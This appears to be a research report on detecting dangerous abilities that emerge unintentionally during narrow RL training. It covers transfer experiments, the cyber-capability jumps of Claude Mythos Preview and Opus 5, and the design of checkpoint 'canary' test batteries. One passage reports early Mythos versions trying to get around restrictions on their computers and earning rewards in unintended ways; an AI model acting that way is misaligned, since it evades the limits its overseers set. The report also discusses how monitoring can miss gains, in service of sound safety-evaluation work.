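The proof makes the strong simplifying assumptions that the library of strategies and the model's internal representation of each problem are fixed, and that the training problems are unrelated to each other. Cheng and colleagues do not measure the overlaps in their real models, so they can use the theorem to interpret results but not to predict them.

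### The same data, two models

The theorem implies that identical training can help one model and hurt another, because the outcome depends on the strategies each model preferred at the start. This happened when Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT the same mathematics training. On eight of 14 off-domain benchmarks, one model improved while the other got worse.

| Benchmark | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
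|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0% → 23.6% | 24.4% → 21.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| ToolUse | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| CoQA (reading comprehension) | 11.8% → 53.6% | 52.3% → 78.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |
| WildGuardTest (refusing the right requests) | 74.0% → 66.3% | 77.1% → 75.9% |

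The comparison is flawed because Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and Qwen had not. Some of Qwen's gains may therefore reflect only better presentation of its answers, and its 42-point rise in reading comprehension almost certainly does. The last row shows that mathematics training can also change which requests a model refuses, which can change a security score without a change in ability.

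Cheng and colleagues tested whether strategies had shifted by collecting 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, both before and after training, and having another language model group the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming task, all 16 original answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 later answers used a faster binary search.

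The starting model may already have used those methods occasionally, and training may only have made them common enough to see. If the starting model used a method 5% of the time, there would be a 44% chance that none of 16 samples included it.

The clearest gains came on BoxNet, a puzzle task that requires a plan for moving coloured boxes to their targets. Qwen improved on both Pass@1 and Pass@1024 after mathematics training. When the training data also included some code, its Pass@1024 reached 67%, compared with 51% after mathematics alone. The number of puzzles Gemma solved at least once rose from 16 to 30 out of 100, although its Pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. It lost 2,819 correct answers on the puzzles it could already solve and gained 1,011 on the 14 new ones.

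The starting Gemma model failed one of those puzzles in all 1,024 attempts, which puts its chance of success per attempt below about 0.3%. After training only on mathematics, Gemma solved it in 749 of 1,024 attempts, or 73%. The benchmark's Pass@1 fell during the same training, so the average hid this gain. A canary battery is meant to catch this kind of change, which could have been dangerous if the puzzle had been a step in a cyberattack.

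### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Researchers have long disputed whether such a gain counts as a new ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

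Because a model can reach a correct answer by luck, Yue and colleagues also checked its reasoning. The starting model produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 hardest school word problems it ever solved. They conclude that current RLVR makes existing solutions easier to find but doesn't add new ones, while training on a stronger model's answers can.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued the opposite in *ProRL*. They claimed that prolonged training lets a model solve problems that its starting version could not solve even with extensive sampling, according to the summary in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026).

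Yang's comparison of 20 models mostly supports Yue and colleagues. Yang splits each gain into finishing in time, being right more often once finished, and "reach", which counts problems that one model solves and the other gets wrong in all eight attempts. On physics, which was off-domain for nearly all of these models, finishing in time added an average of 1.7 points, being right more often added 2.6, and reach added 0.3. Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any test set.

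Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, either by sampling more answers or by reading the work, and confirmed only 3.5% of them as new. Models trained for more steps did not have noticeably more reach (the correlation was 0.13), which counts somewhat against the *ProRL* claim.

Abdulsalam and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side because they controlled everything their model had seen. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then used reinforcement learning on a mix of easier and harder problems. For the harder 40%, the step-by-step solution exceeded the answer limit, so the model needed shortcuts that combined several rules. The original training data contained no such shortcuts. At the two hardest levels, the model solved no problems with 1,024 attempts before reinforcement learning,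 but solved them reliably within 16 attempts afterward.

The shortcuts, which were valid combinations of rules, began to spread only around training iteration 5,000 and became more common than single steps around 12,500. The team got a similar result with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. A short trial run could miss gains of this kind.

Studies of models' internal activity are also divided, partly by length of training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at problems that a model solved only after training. The starting model solved 23.5% of them in one attempt, 91% within 16 and all within 64. The paper still credits sustained training with a modest real gain in reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were close to zero early in training and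 grew steadily.

Pass@N alone can't settle the dispute. Cheng and colleagues prove that a change in how often a model uses its existing strategies can by itself raise or lower Pass@N, because the score depends heavily on problems that the model solves about once in N attempts. On balance, most gains in the published runs look like existing abilities becoming more reliable. The symbol experiments show that reinforcement learning can also combine existing skills into new procedures, at least when training is long and the problems require it.

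### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report surprising evidence that models have unused abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems but rewarded its answers at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and 24.1 points when they rewarded only incorrect ones.

Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so Shao and colleagues looked for an existing behavior that training had strengthened. Qwen often worked through problems by writing Python code that it didn't run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random or incorrect rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to around 90% or more. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked an equally useful behavior, mostly gained little or got worse.

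Researchers still disagree about the cause. In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues blame clipping, a rule that limits how far each training step can move the model and that can favour what the model already tends to do. Others suspect that Qwen had memorised the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, notes that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It also notes that the gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that this kind of training shifts a model towards retrieving stored answers.

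Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues also saw gains on newly generated problems. They also replaced the training questions with random tokens, keeping only an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. When the rewards were random too, the best of 32 runs raised an OLMo checkpoint's score from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run scored above 23%.

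These results suggest a control for a canary battery. If a security score rises during mathematics training, the developer can train other copies of the starting model with random rewards. If their scores also rise, the mathematics had little to do with the gain, and the starting model was closer to the ability than its score suggested. The developer would need several copies because Mao and colleagues' results varied widely from run to run.

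### Why a more reliable ability can still be dangerous

A gain can matter even if the starting model could already do the task once in a thousand attempts. Suppose a cyberattack requires five steps in a row. A model that succeeds at each step 10% of the time completes the attack once in 100,000 attempts. At 80% per step, a model completes it about one time in three, though it may have no ability that the first model lacked.

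Retrying does not always make up for low reliability. A failed intrusion may alert the defenders, and an amateur with a thousand sets of laboratory instructions cannot tell which one is correct. An expert who can check the results may already have been able to use the weaker model. Greater reliability therefore helps unskilled people most, which is a reason for a battery to track Pass@1 as well as Pass@N.

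Whether an ability is old or new still affects how to respond to an alarm. If the model already had the ability, going back to an earlier checkpoint removes less of the danger than the scores suggest, because a little more training or a better prompt might bring it out again.

### Can a developer predict off-domain scores?

Cheng and colleagues tested whether scores early in a run predict later ones. They fitted two standard curves to Qwen's scores on five benchmarks during the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing used. With C for computing and R₀ for the starting score, the curves are:

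- Log-linear: R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C / C_ref). Each doubling of computing adds the same number of points, for ever.
- Log-sigmoid: R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B). The score bends towards a ceiling A and is halfway there at C_mid.

Both curves predicted the mathematics scores well but were less reliable for the two off-domain benchmarks, which covered programming and planning. For the model trained only on mathematics, the log-sigmoid curve explained 98% of the variation in MATH-500 scores over the first 200 steps, compared with 88% for programming and 86% for planning. The programming curve also implied an eventual score of 100%, with the halfway point at more than a million GPU-hours, hundreds of times what the run had used. A curve can therefore fit past scores tolerably well without being useful for predicting the final score.

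The log-linear and log-sigmoid curves look almost identical over the first 200 steps and separate only later, so nobody could have known at step 200 which would do better. The log-linear curve did better for the model trained on mathematics alone, and the log-sigmoid curve was generally better for the one trained on mathematics and code. The average over all five benchmarks was also smoother than some of the individual scores, so a good forecast of the average does not guarantee a good forecast for a single canary task.

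Cheng and colleagues prove that both curves are good approximations over a short stretch of training. But their proof assumes that transfer is positive, and a developer running a canary battery needs to find out whether it is. The curves also need scores from the run itself, so they can't provide the prediction the developer should write down before training starts. Neither curve can reverse direction, so one fitted to the first 100 steps of the Guru team's run on hard mathematics problems could not have predicted the collapse in HumanEval accuracy that followed.

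## Has a dangerous ability appeared that training did not aim at?

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them far more reliably than the company's earlier models. Anthropic described this ability as a side effect of making the model better at coding, reasoning and working independently. The company gave access only to a limited group of partners for defensive work.

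However, Mythos Preview was a new model trained on many kinds of text and tasks. The case shows that a dangerous ability can grow without anyone aiming at it, but not that narrow training can produce one.

### From two working exploits to 181

To hack a program, an attacker has to find a vulnerability, which is a flaw in the code, and then develop an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something the program should prevent. Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best model, was already good at finding vulnerabilities but could hardly ever exploit them. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), it had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software before its release in February 2026.

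Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in part of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 and gained partial control another 29 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview puts the number of attempts at 250, a success rate of 72%. The test was easier than a real attack because it left out some of the browser's defences.

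Almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two, Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts but completed an exploit in only 4.4%, according to the chart values in hugobowne's *Firefox 147*. Counted by distinct flaws, the improvement was from one to four. A developer therefore learns much less about a general gain from 250 attempts on a few related problems than from 250 different problems.

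In a second, much broader test, Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where a program accepts input. It grades the worst crash on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control of what the program does next (tier 5). Opus 4.6 reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, added a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and reached tier 5 on ten separate targets.

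Ten successes in 7,000 attempts is a rate of about 0.14%, so a canary battery that recorded only the average would miss them.

### Did Anthropic train the model to hack?

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these abilities. Outsiders can't check this because the training data and tasks are private.

Beren Millidge, who works on training language models, suspects instead that Mythos Preview was the first model to receive serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. Hacking would suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) almost perfectly, because there is plenty of open-source software to practise on and a program can check whether an attack worked. Anthropic had also already built the infrastructure for training on coding tasks. Millidge notes that scores rose enormously in security, substantially in software engineering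 and less in most other areas, and thinks a spike in one skill usually comes from training on that skill. Millidge presents this explanation as speculation and claims no inside information.

Millidge adds that Anthropic could easily have turned its own safety tests for hacking into training tasks. A developer who trained a model on canary tasks would teach it the ability the tasks were meant to detect.

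Two other Anthropic publications make the conjecture more plausible. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) described the hacking skills of earlier models as by-products of general training, but reported that a team had deliberately made Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching flaws, while avoiding work on advanced exploitation. An undated job advertisement, *Research Engineer*, describes a "Cybersecurity RL team" that builds training tasks in defensive security and puts its work into production training runs. Neither document shows what went into Mythos Preview, but they suggest a middle possibility, in which Anthropic trained the model to find and fix flaws and it learned to exploit them as a result.

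The model may also have practised hacking during training, even though nobody chose to teach it. Anthropic reports that early versions sometimes tried to get around restrictions on the computers they were using to finish a task. While monitoring training, it had also seen loosely similar behaviour, in which the model earned rewards in unintended ways. If some of those shortcuts involved breaking restrictions, training would have rewarded a little hacking.

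The strongest point in Anthropic's favour is that the model's general ability also jumped. Anthropic's index, which combines hundreds of benchmarks, rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as it had earlier, depending on where the earlier period ends. The estimate is rough because few benchmarks were hard enough for the new model. Still, a model that improves this much overall should also get better at hacking, which is closely related to programming.

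Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated the security gain by combining about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploitation. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Epoch AI found much less certain evidence of a leap in the ability to find software flaws. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's defensive programme included up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so the organisations may have just searched harder. In curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

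These results show how large the gain was, but not what caused it. The clearest improvement was in exploitation, the skill that Anthropic said in 2025 it had avoided training. This favours the company's account, unless Anthropic had changed its practice by the time it trained Mythos Preview.

### Claude Opus 5

A second case, Claude Opus 5 from July 2026, comes with a firmer statement about training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks". In the launch announcement, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic says it intentionally avoided such training for both Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

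Even so, Opus 5's hacking scores rose steeply. The table gives results from the system card, as reported by NeuralTrust, Quartz (2026) and onyxdigital, in *It was in the system card*. The last column is for Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates as only modestly better at exploitation than its predecessor, Mythos Preview.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects: targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
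| Open-source projects: targets with top score | – | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |

If Anthropic's statement is accurate, Opus 5 is better evidence of an untargeted gain than Mythos Preview is. Neither Opus model was trained on cyber tasks, so a change in cyber training can't explain the rise from 22 to 131. General improvement alone raised the success rate from occasional to about half the time.

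Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were nearly level at finding flaws, but Mythos 5 was much better at exploiting them. This remaining gap is harder to interpret. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes it partly to Opus 5's lack of cyber training and suspects that model size also matters. If the lack of training is the main reason, targeted training may have contributed to the Mythos models' abilities after all. Nobody outside Anthropic can separate the two explanations without comparing versions of the same model trained with and without cyber tasks.

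Avoiding cyber tasks also doesn't keep security out of the training data, so a model can still gain much of the relevant knowledge. Opus 5 learned partly from public web pages, which presumably included a great deal of writing about software flaws.

### Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. This is the closest thing in the public record to a canary series for a dangerous ability, though two checkpoints make a very short series.

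AISI used two "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. One, The Last Ones, represents a company network, and its attack has 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, represents an organisation that runs industrial equipment. Neither range has active defenders or penalises a model for setting off security alerts.

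AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. The earlier checkpoint could not finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so its failure shows little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

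AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI concludes that ability can jump notably without a new model release.

Ten attempts are too few for either change to be convincing alone. If two equally good checkpoints had nine successes between them in ten attempts each, a split of three and six or more uneven would occur 37% of the time. For Cooling Tower, a split as uneven as zero and three would occur 21% of the time, assuming the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts.

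Other tests make it much more likely that the improvement was real. The April release of Mythos Preview scored much higher on Epoch AI's combined index than an early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Some people were using the early version's results, which helps explain the disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was exceptional.

Anthropic first gave its staff an early version on 24 February and released the model to partners on 7 April, so the two checkpoints may have been only weeks apart. The published results don't show how many training steps separated them or what the training contained. If it included security tasks, then training did aim at the improvement between them.

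### What would a canary battery have shown?

The answer depends heavily on the choice of tests, because Mythos Preview scored at or close to the maximum on many of the existing ones. One of these was Cybench, a set of hacking competition problems. In February 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 35.9% of them within ten attempts. Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% later that year. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 of the problems, and it solved all of them on every attempt.

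AISI's shorter security tasks had almost the same problem. Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time, even under a tight token limit, so AISI could tell that the model had beaten the previous trend but not by how much. Under that trend, the length of task that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months.

In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that no public exploitation benchmark was hard enough when Mythos Preview came out. Two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared over the following weeks. The table shows how much of the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each test could detect.

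| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Available before the April release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced | 67% | 83% | Yes |
| The Last Ones: average steps | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 (earlier checkpoint) | Yes, at AISI |
| Firefox: working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 | Yes, at Anthropic |
| Crash ladder: tier 5 | 0 in about 7,000 | 10 in about 7,000 | Yes, at Anthropic |
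| ExploitBench: full control | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 | No |
| ExploitGym: intended flaw exploited | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 | No |

A battery containing only CyberGym would probably have raised an alarm, since a 16-point rise across 1,507 tasks is large. But it would have been misleading about what had changed, because CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description, which earlier models already did well. Epoch AI considers the benchmark essentially saturated, partly because some of the descriptions are too vague for any model to succeed.

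The tests that most clearly showed the jump in exploitation ability at the time were not public. Anthropic had the crash ladder and the Firefox test, and AISI had the ranges. Another developer using only public benchmarks in March 2026 could have missed most of the improvement.

Giving partial credit would also have helped reveal the ability. Opus 4.6 wrote almost no working exploits, but it gained at least partial control in 15.2% of its attempts on Firefox, according to hugobowne. It also got halfway through The Last Ones on average, but never finished. A developer who counted only complete successes would have seen scores near zero on both tests and might have assumed the ability was still far off.

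The gain would have been easy to notice at the end of training with the right tests. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so any sensible forecast based on that model would have been far below 181 successes.

It is much less clear whether a battery would have given useful warning. Anthropic takes snapshots at various points in training, and early signs of very strong general ability led it to hold a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use the model widely. It has not published a series of hacking scores from those snapshots, so outsiders can't tell whether crashes at the lower tiers became common long before the first tier-5 result or whether both rose together. They also can't tell whether the gain came during pretraining or the later reinforcement learning. A developer would need to know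 both to decide which tasks to watch and how often to run them.

Even a complete series for Mythos Preview would be an imperfect guide to narrow training. Opus 4.6 was an earlier model, not the starting point for Mythos Preview, which Millidge suspects was also much larger. A developer could test narrow training directly by training a leading model only on mathematics or ordinary programming and running the crash ladder at every checkpoint.

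## Which tasks belong in the battery?

A good battery combines short tests of the skills needed to cause severe harm with ordinary tests that help explain a gain. Developers already identify those skills when they design dangerous-capability evaluations. Most of these evaluations take too long to repeat at every checkpoint, so a battery has to rely on their quickest, fully automated parts.

### Working back from a harm

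The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes the method for cyberattacks. A developer works backwards from a harm to a test:

1. Choose a severe outcome, such as the destruction of critical infrastructure. Past attacks such as NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, help developers to imagine realistic ones.
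2. Write a scenario that specifies the attacker, the flaws they exploit, each stage of the attack and the likely damage.
3. Find the bottleneck, which is the stage that stops this attacker today and where an AI model could help most.
4. Build a test of whether a model can get past it.

The bottleneck depends on the attacker. A novice may be unable to write an exploit at all, while a skilled criminal group may write good ones but have time to attack only a few targets. The Forum's members mostly define dangerous levels of cyber ability by whether a model could let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or could carry out whole attacks alone.

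The Forum suggests testing whether a model can help plan a cyberattack, find an unknown flaw, write complex malware, gain wider access inside a network, or attack a well-defended target from start to finish, and comparing it with the tools people already have. If experts consider practical laboratory skill the bottleneck for biological weapons, a developer would test whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures.

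### Tests quick enough to repeat

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) divides current practice into three types of assessment.

| Type | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Relative capability assessment | Comparing a model's scores, mostly on benchmarks, with those of earlier models | Days |
| Bottleneck assessment | Testing a skill that experts think is holding attackers back, using automated tests, manual tests and expert review | A few days to a couple of weeks |
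| Threat simulation | Acting out much of an attack, for instance by comparing novices who have the model's help with novices who don't | No fixed time, but "extremely resource intensive" |

Only benchmarks require few enough resources for routine use at checkpoints. Running them need not slow training. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, describes testing checkpoints on separate machines while training continued. The Frontier Model Forum calls lightweight checks of this kind "leading indicators". As of April 2025, some developers had begun building dashboards to follow them in real time, but this was not yet established practice.

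Bottleneck assessments often begin with automated tests, which are the best source of canary tasks. A developer could run these tests at every checkpoint and the rest of the assessment only after an alarm.

The Forum also suggests measuring perplexity on specialist text, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. It can reveal gradual progress even when a model fails every question. But a model that predicts a security manual well may not be able to break into a computer, so perplexity is at best a supplement.

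### Choosing the tasks

A battery for a model learning to code should include tasks close to programming, such as finding security flaws, and tasks with no obvious connection, such as recalling obscure facts. Science and planning fall in between. Performance on the closest tasks is the most likely to improve, but scores on distant ones can also jump, as the medical score did after mathematics training in Hu and colleagues' study. Distant tasks also help explain gains elsewhere. If the scores for security and obscure facts both rise by eight points, the model has probably become better at finishing or formatting its answers, since code training teaches few obscure facts.

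Planning and tool use belong in almost any battery because many harms depend on them. Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *Safety by Measurement* that abilities that seem manageable separately can be dangerous together, for example when a model can both recognise a test and deceive. At least one canary task should therefore require several skills at once.

The starting model should solve most of the tasks sometimes but not usually. Scores on a test that is too hard can stay flat for a long time while a model improves. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) tracked a 3-billion-parameter model on Portuguese benchmarks during pretraining. On some of them, the model needed between 755 billion and more than a trillion tokens of training to beat the baseline score by 5%.

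Even a hard test can quickly become too easy. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be extremely difficult. Canary tasks with starting scores between roughly 10% and 60% would leave room for scores to rise or fall.

However, some dangerous abilities start near zero, and a battery without them would miss the changes that matter most. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing such abilities by splitting a difficult challenge into its component skills or by giving partial credit, as Anthropic's crash scale does.

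Scores also have to be steady enough to reveal a real change. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compares how well a benchmark separates different models with how much a single model's score varies across its last few checkpoints. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, has little of this variation but separates models poorly. Scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, vary more but separate models well.

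*Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model, describes two ways of handling a noisy test. The developers dropped yes/no tests such as BoolQ because models tended to switch between favouring yes and favouring no. They kept CruxEval, which asks a model to predict a program's inputs and outputs, because it measured something useful, but they left it out of the average. A canary battery should do the same with a noisy test when it is the only one available for a dangerous skill.

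The battery should not be limited to tasks on which scores rise smoothly. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes choosing benchmarks on which a small Hindi model's scores climbed steadily during pretraining. This method is sensible for tracking intended progress, but a canary battery chosen this way could exclude a test on which scores stay flat and then jump.

The developer should also write new items, keep them private and replace some of them regularly. Code training makes leaks especially likely because people publish solutions to hacking competitions alongside other code. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that models may solve some of these problems because they saw the solutions in training. The developer should score the starting model on each new item too, or it can't separate a change in ability from a change in difficulty.

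### A battery for a model learning to code

Suppose a developer uses RLVR to train a model on ordinary programming tasks and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. The table shows a possible battery. The starting scores and total output lengths are invented. Each total is the number of items, times the attempts at each, times an assumed average output length.

| Test | Distance from code | Reason for including it | Starting score | Scoring rule | Tokens per checkpoint |
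|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the flaw in a short program (300 items, 4 attempts each) | Near | An early step in many cyberattacks | 35% | Half credit for the right function, full credit for the right line and cause | 2.4 million |
| 2. Exploit flaws planted in small programs (50 items, 10 attempts) | Near | A likely bottleneck for novices | 20% cause a crash, 1% gain full control | Five tiers, from a crash to full control | 20 million |
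| 3. Cross a simulated network (10 items, 10 attempts) | Near | Combines security, planning and tool use | 2 of 8 steps | One point per step | 10 million |
| 4. Competition mathematics (100 items, 8 attempts) | Near | Shows how much ordinary reasoning has changed | 40% | Correct answer | 4 million |
| 5. Choose and call software tools (480 items, 4 attempts) | Middle | Needed for most work done without supervision | 60% | Half for the right tool, half for the right inputs | 1 million |
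| 6. Planning puzzles (200 items, 8 attempts) | Middle | Many harms require long plans | 15% | Share of goals reached | 6.4 million |
| 7. Graduate science questions (500 items, 1 attempt) | Middle | Covers many subjects cheaply | 40% | Correct short answer | 1.5 million |
| 8. Find the mistake in a harmless laboratory procedure (150 items, 4 attempts) | Far | Laboratory skill may be a bottleneck for biological weapons | 30% | Points for the mistake, its cause and a fix | 1.2 million |
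| 9. Recall obscure facts (1,000 items, 1 attempt) | Far | Should stay flat, so it serves as a control | 30% | Correct answer | 0.1 million |
| 10. Respond to harmful requests (200 items, 1 attempt) | Far | Shows whether the model has become more willing to help | Refuses 85% | Share refused | 0.1 million |

Tests 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10 are the same size as comparable ones in the battery that Thede and colleagues built to measure forgetting. Altogether, the model would write about 47 million tokens per checkpoint. At an assumed price of $2 per million, that would cost a little under $100, plus the cost of the computers that run the simulated networks. Tests 2 and 3 account for almost two-thirds of the tokens, so running them less often would save money, but they are also the closest to a real attack.

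The battery leaves out SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, because this training run is meant to raise the model's score on it. A higher score would therefore be weak evidence that the model had also become better at hacking, even though the Frontier Model Forum lists SWE-bench Verified among the benchmarks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cite in connection with cyber abilities.

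The pattern of scores matters more than any single score. If the share of attempts that cause a crash in test 2 rises from 20% to 35% while tests 9 and 10 stay flat, the model may well have become better at exploiting flaws. If its refusal rate on harmful requests also falls from 85% to 60%, it may just be attempting tasks it used to decline. If nearly every score rises, including the one for obscure facts, the developer should first check whether the model is finishing more of its answers.

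### Why a score can mislead

Leaked answers are the simplest problem to check for. The developer can write new items of similar difficulty and test both the starting model and the checkpoint on them. If the checkpoint does better than the starting model only on the old items, its training data probably included them.

A model can also get better at a type of question without learning more about the subject. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

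The team then trained all the models on the same practice problems and tested them again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. Both gaps shrank to about half a point.

Much of the MMLU gap came from the question format. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when the team checked which answer the model rated as the most likely continuation of the question. When the team listed the options and asked the model to pick one, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. Removing the multiple-choice format from MMLU reduced their lead there to less than a point.

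A developer could use the same remedy after an alarm, giving the starting model and the checkpoint identical practice before testing both again. The practice need not involve dangerous material, since the general multiple-choice questions in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment also removed the gaps on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. A gain that remains after the practice is better evidence of a new ability, but one that disappears is harder to interpret, because practice can teach the subject as well as the format, especially when the practice set is as large as 600,000 mathematics problems.

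Practice can also make a test more sensitive. Before practice, the older models began to score above chance on MMLU only at about the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice examples, they began to do so at about the scale of Pythia 410M, which is 17 times smaller. A canary score at chance may therefore mean that the model can't handle the format.

A refusal usually counts as a failure, so a score can also change when the model refuses more or less often. Training can cause either change. Thede and colleagues found that SFT on a mixture of legal and general data cut Gemma models' score for attempting tasks with missing information by 54.9%, while training on pairs of better and worse answers cut Llama models' score for refusing unsafe requests by 7.1%.

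The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping test versions of a model that have fewer safety restrictions. Producing one at every checkpoint would take extra training, which could change the scores. For routine checks, it is simpler to count refusals separately and rely mostly on harmless tasks that require the same skills as the dangerous ones.

Harmless tasks may not improve at the same rate as the dangerous ability, just as skill in Liu and colleagues' simulated household did not carry over to the laboratory. Experts can also choose the wrong bottleneck. In the Forum's example, a model that fails a test of whether it can devise new biological threats may still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested.

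A developer can check a harmless task by seeing whether earlier models that did better on it also did better in full dangerous-capability evaluations. The Forum similarly suggests using threat simulations to calibrate bottleneck tests. But few models have undergone such simulations, and a relationship that holds across general-purpose models might not hold when training targets a single skill.

### Adapting a battery built to find losses

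Thede and colleagues' CapTrack would give a developer a useful starting point. It separates what a model can do from what it does by default and from how reliably it follows instructions, which would help distinguish a gain in ability from a change in willingness or formatting. It also keeps testing manageable by sampling large benchmarks, using, for example, 500 of the 26,500 graduate-level questions in SuperGPQA.

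A canary battery should report raw scores as well as CapTrack's relative changes, which exaggerate gains from a low start. CapTrack expresses each change as a percentage of the starting score, so a rise from 1% to 3% counts as a 200% gain, while a rise from 60% to 70% counts as only about 17%. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that this makes models with high starting scores look more stable.

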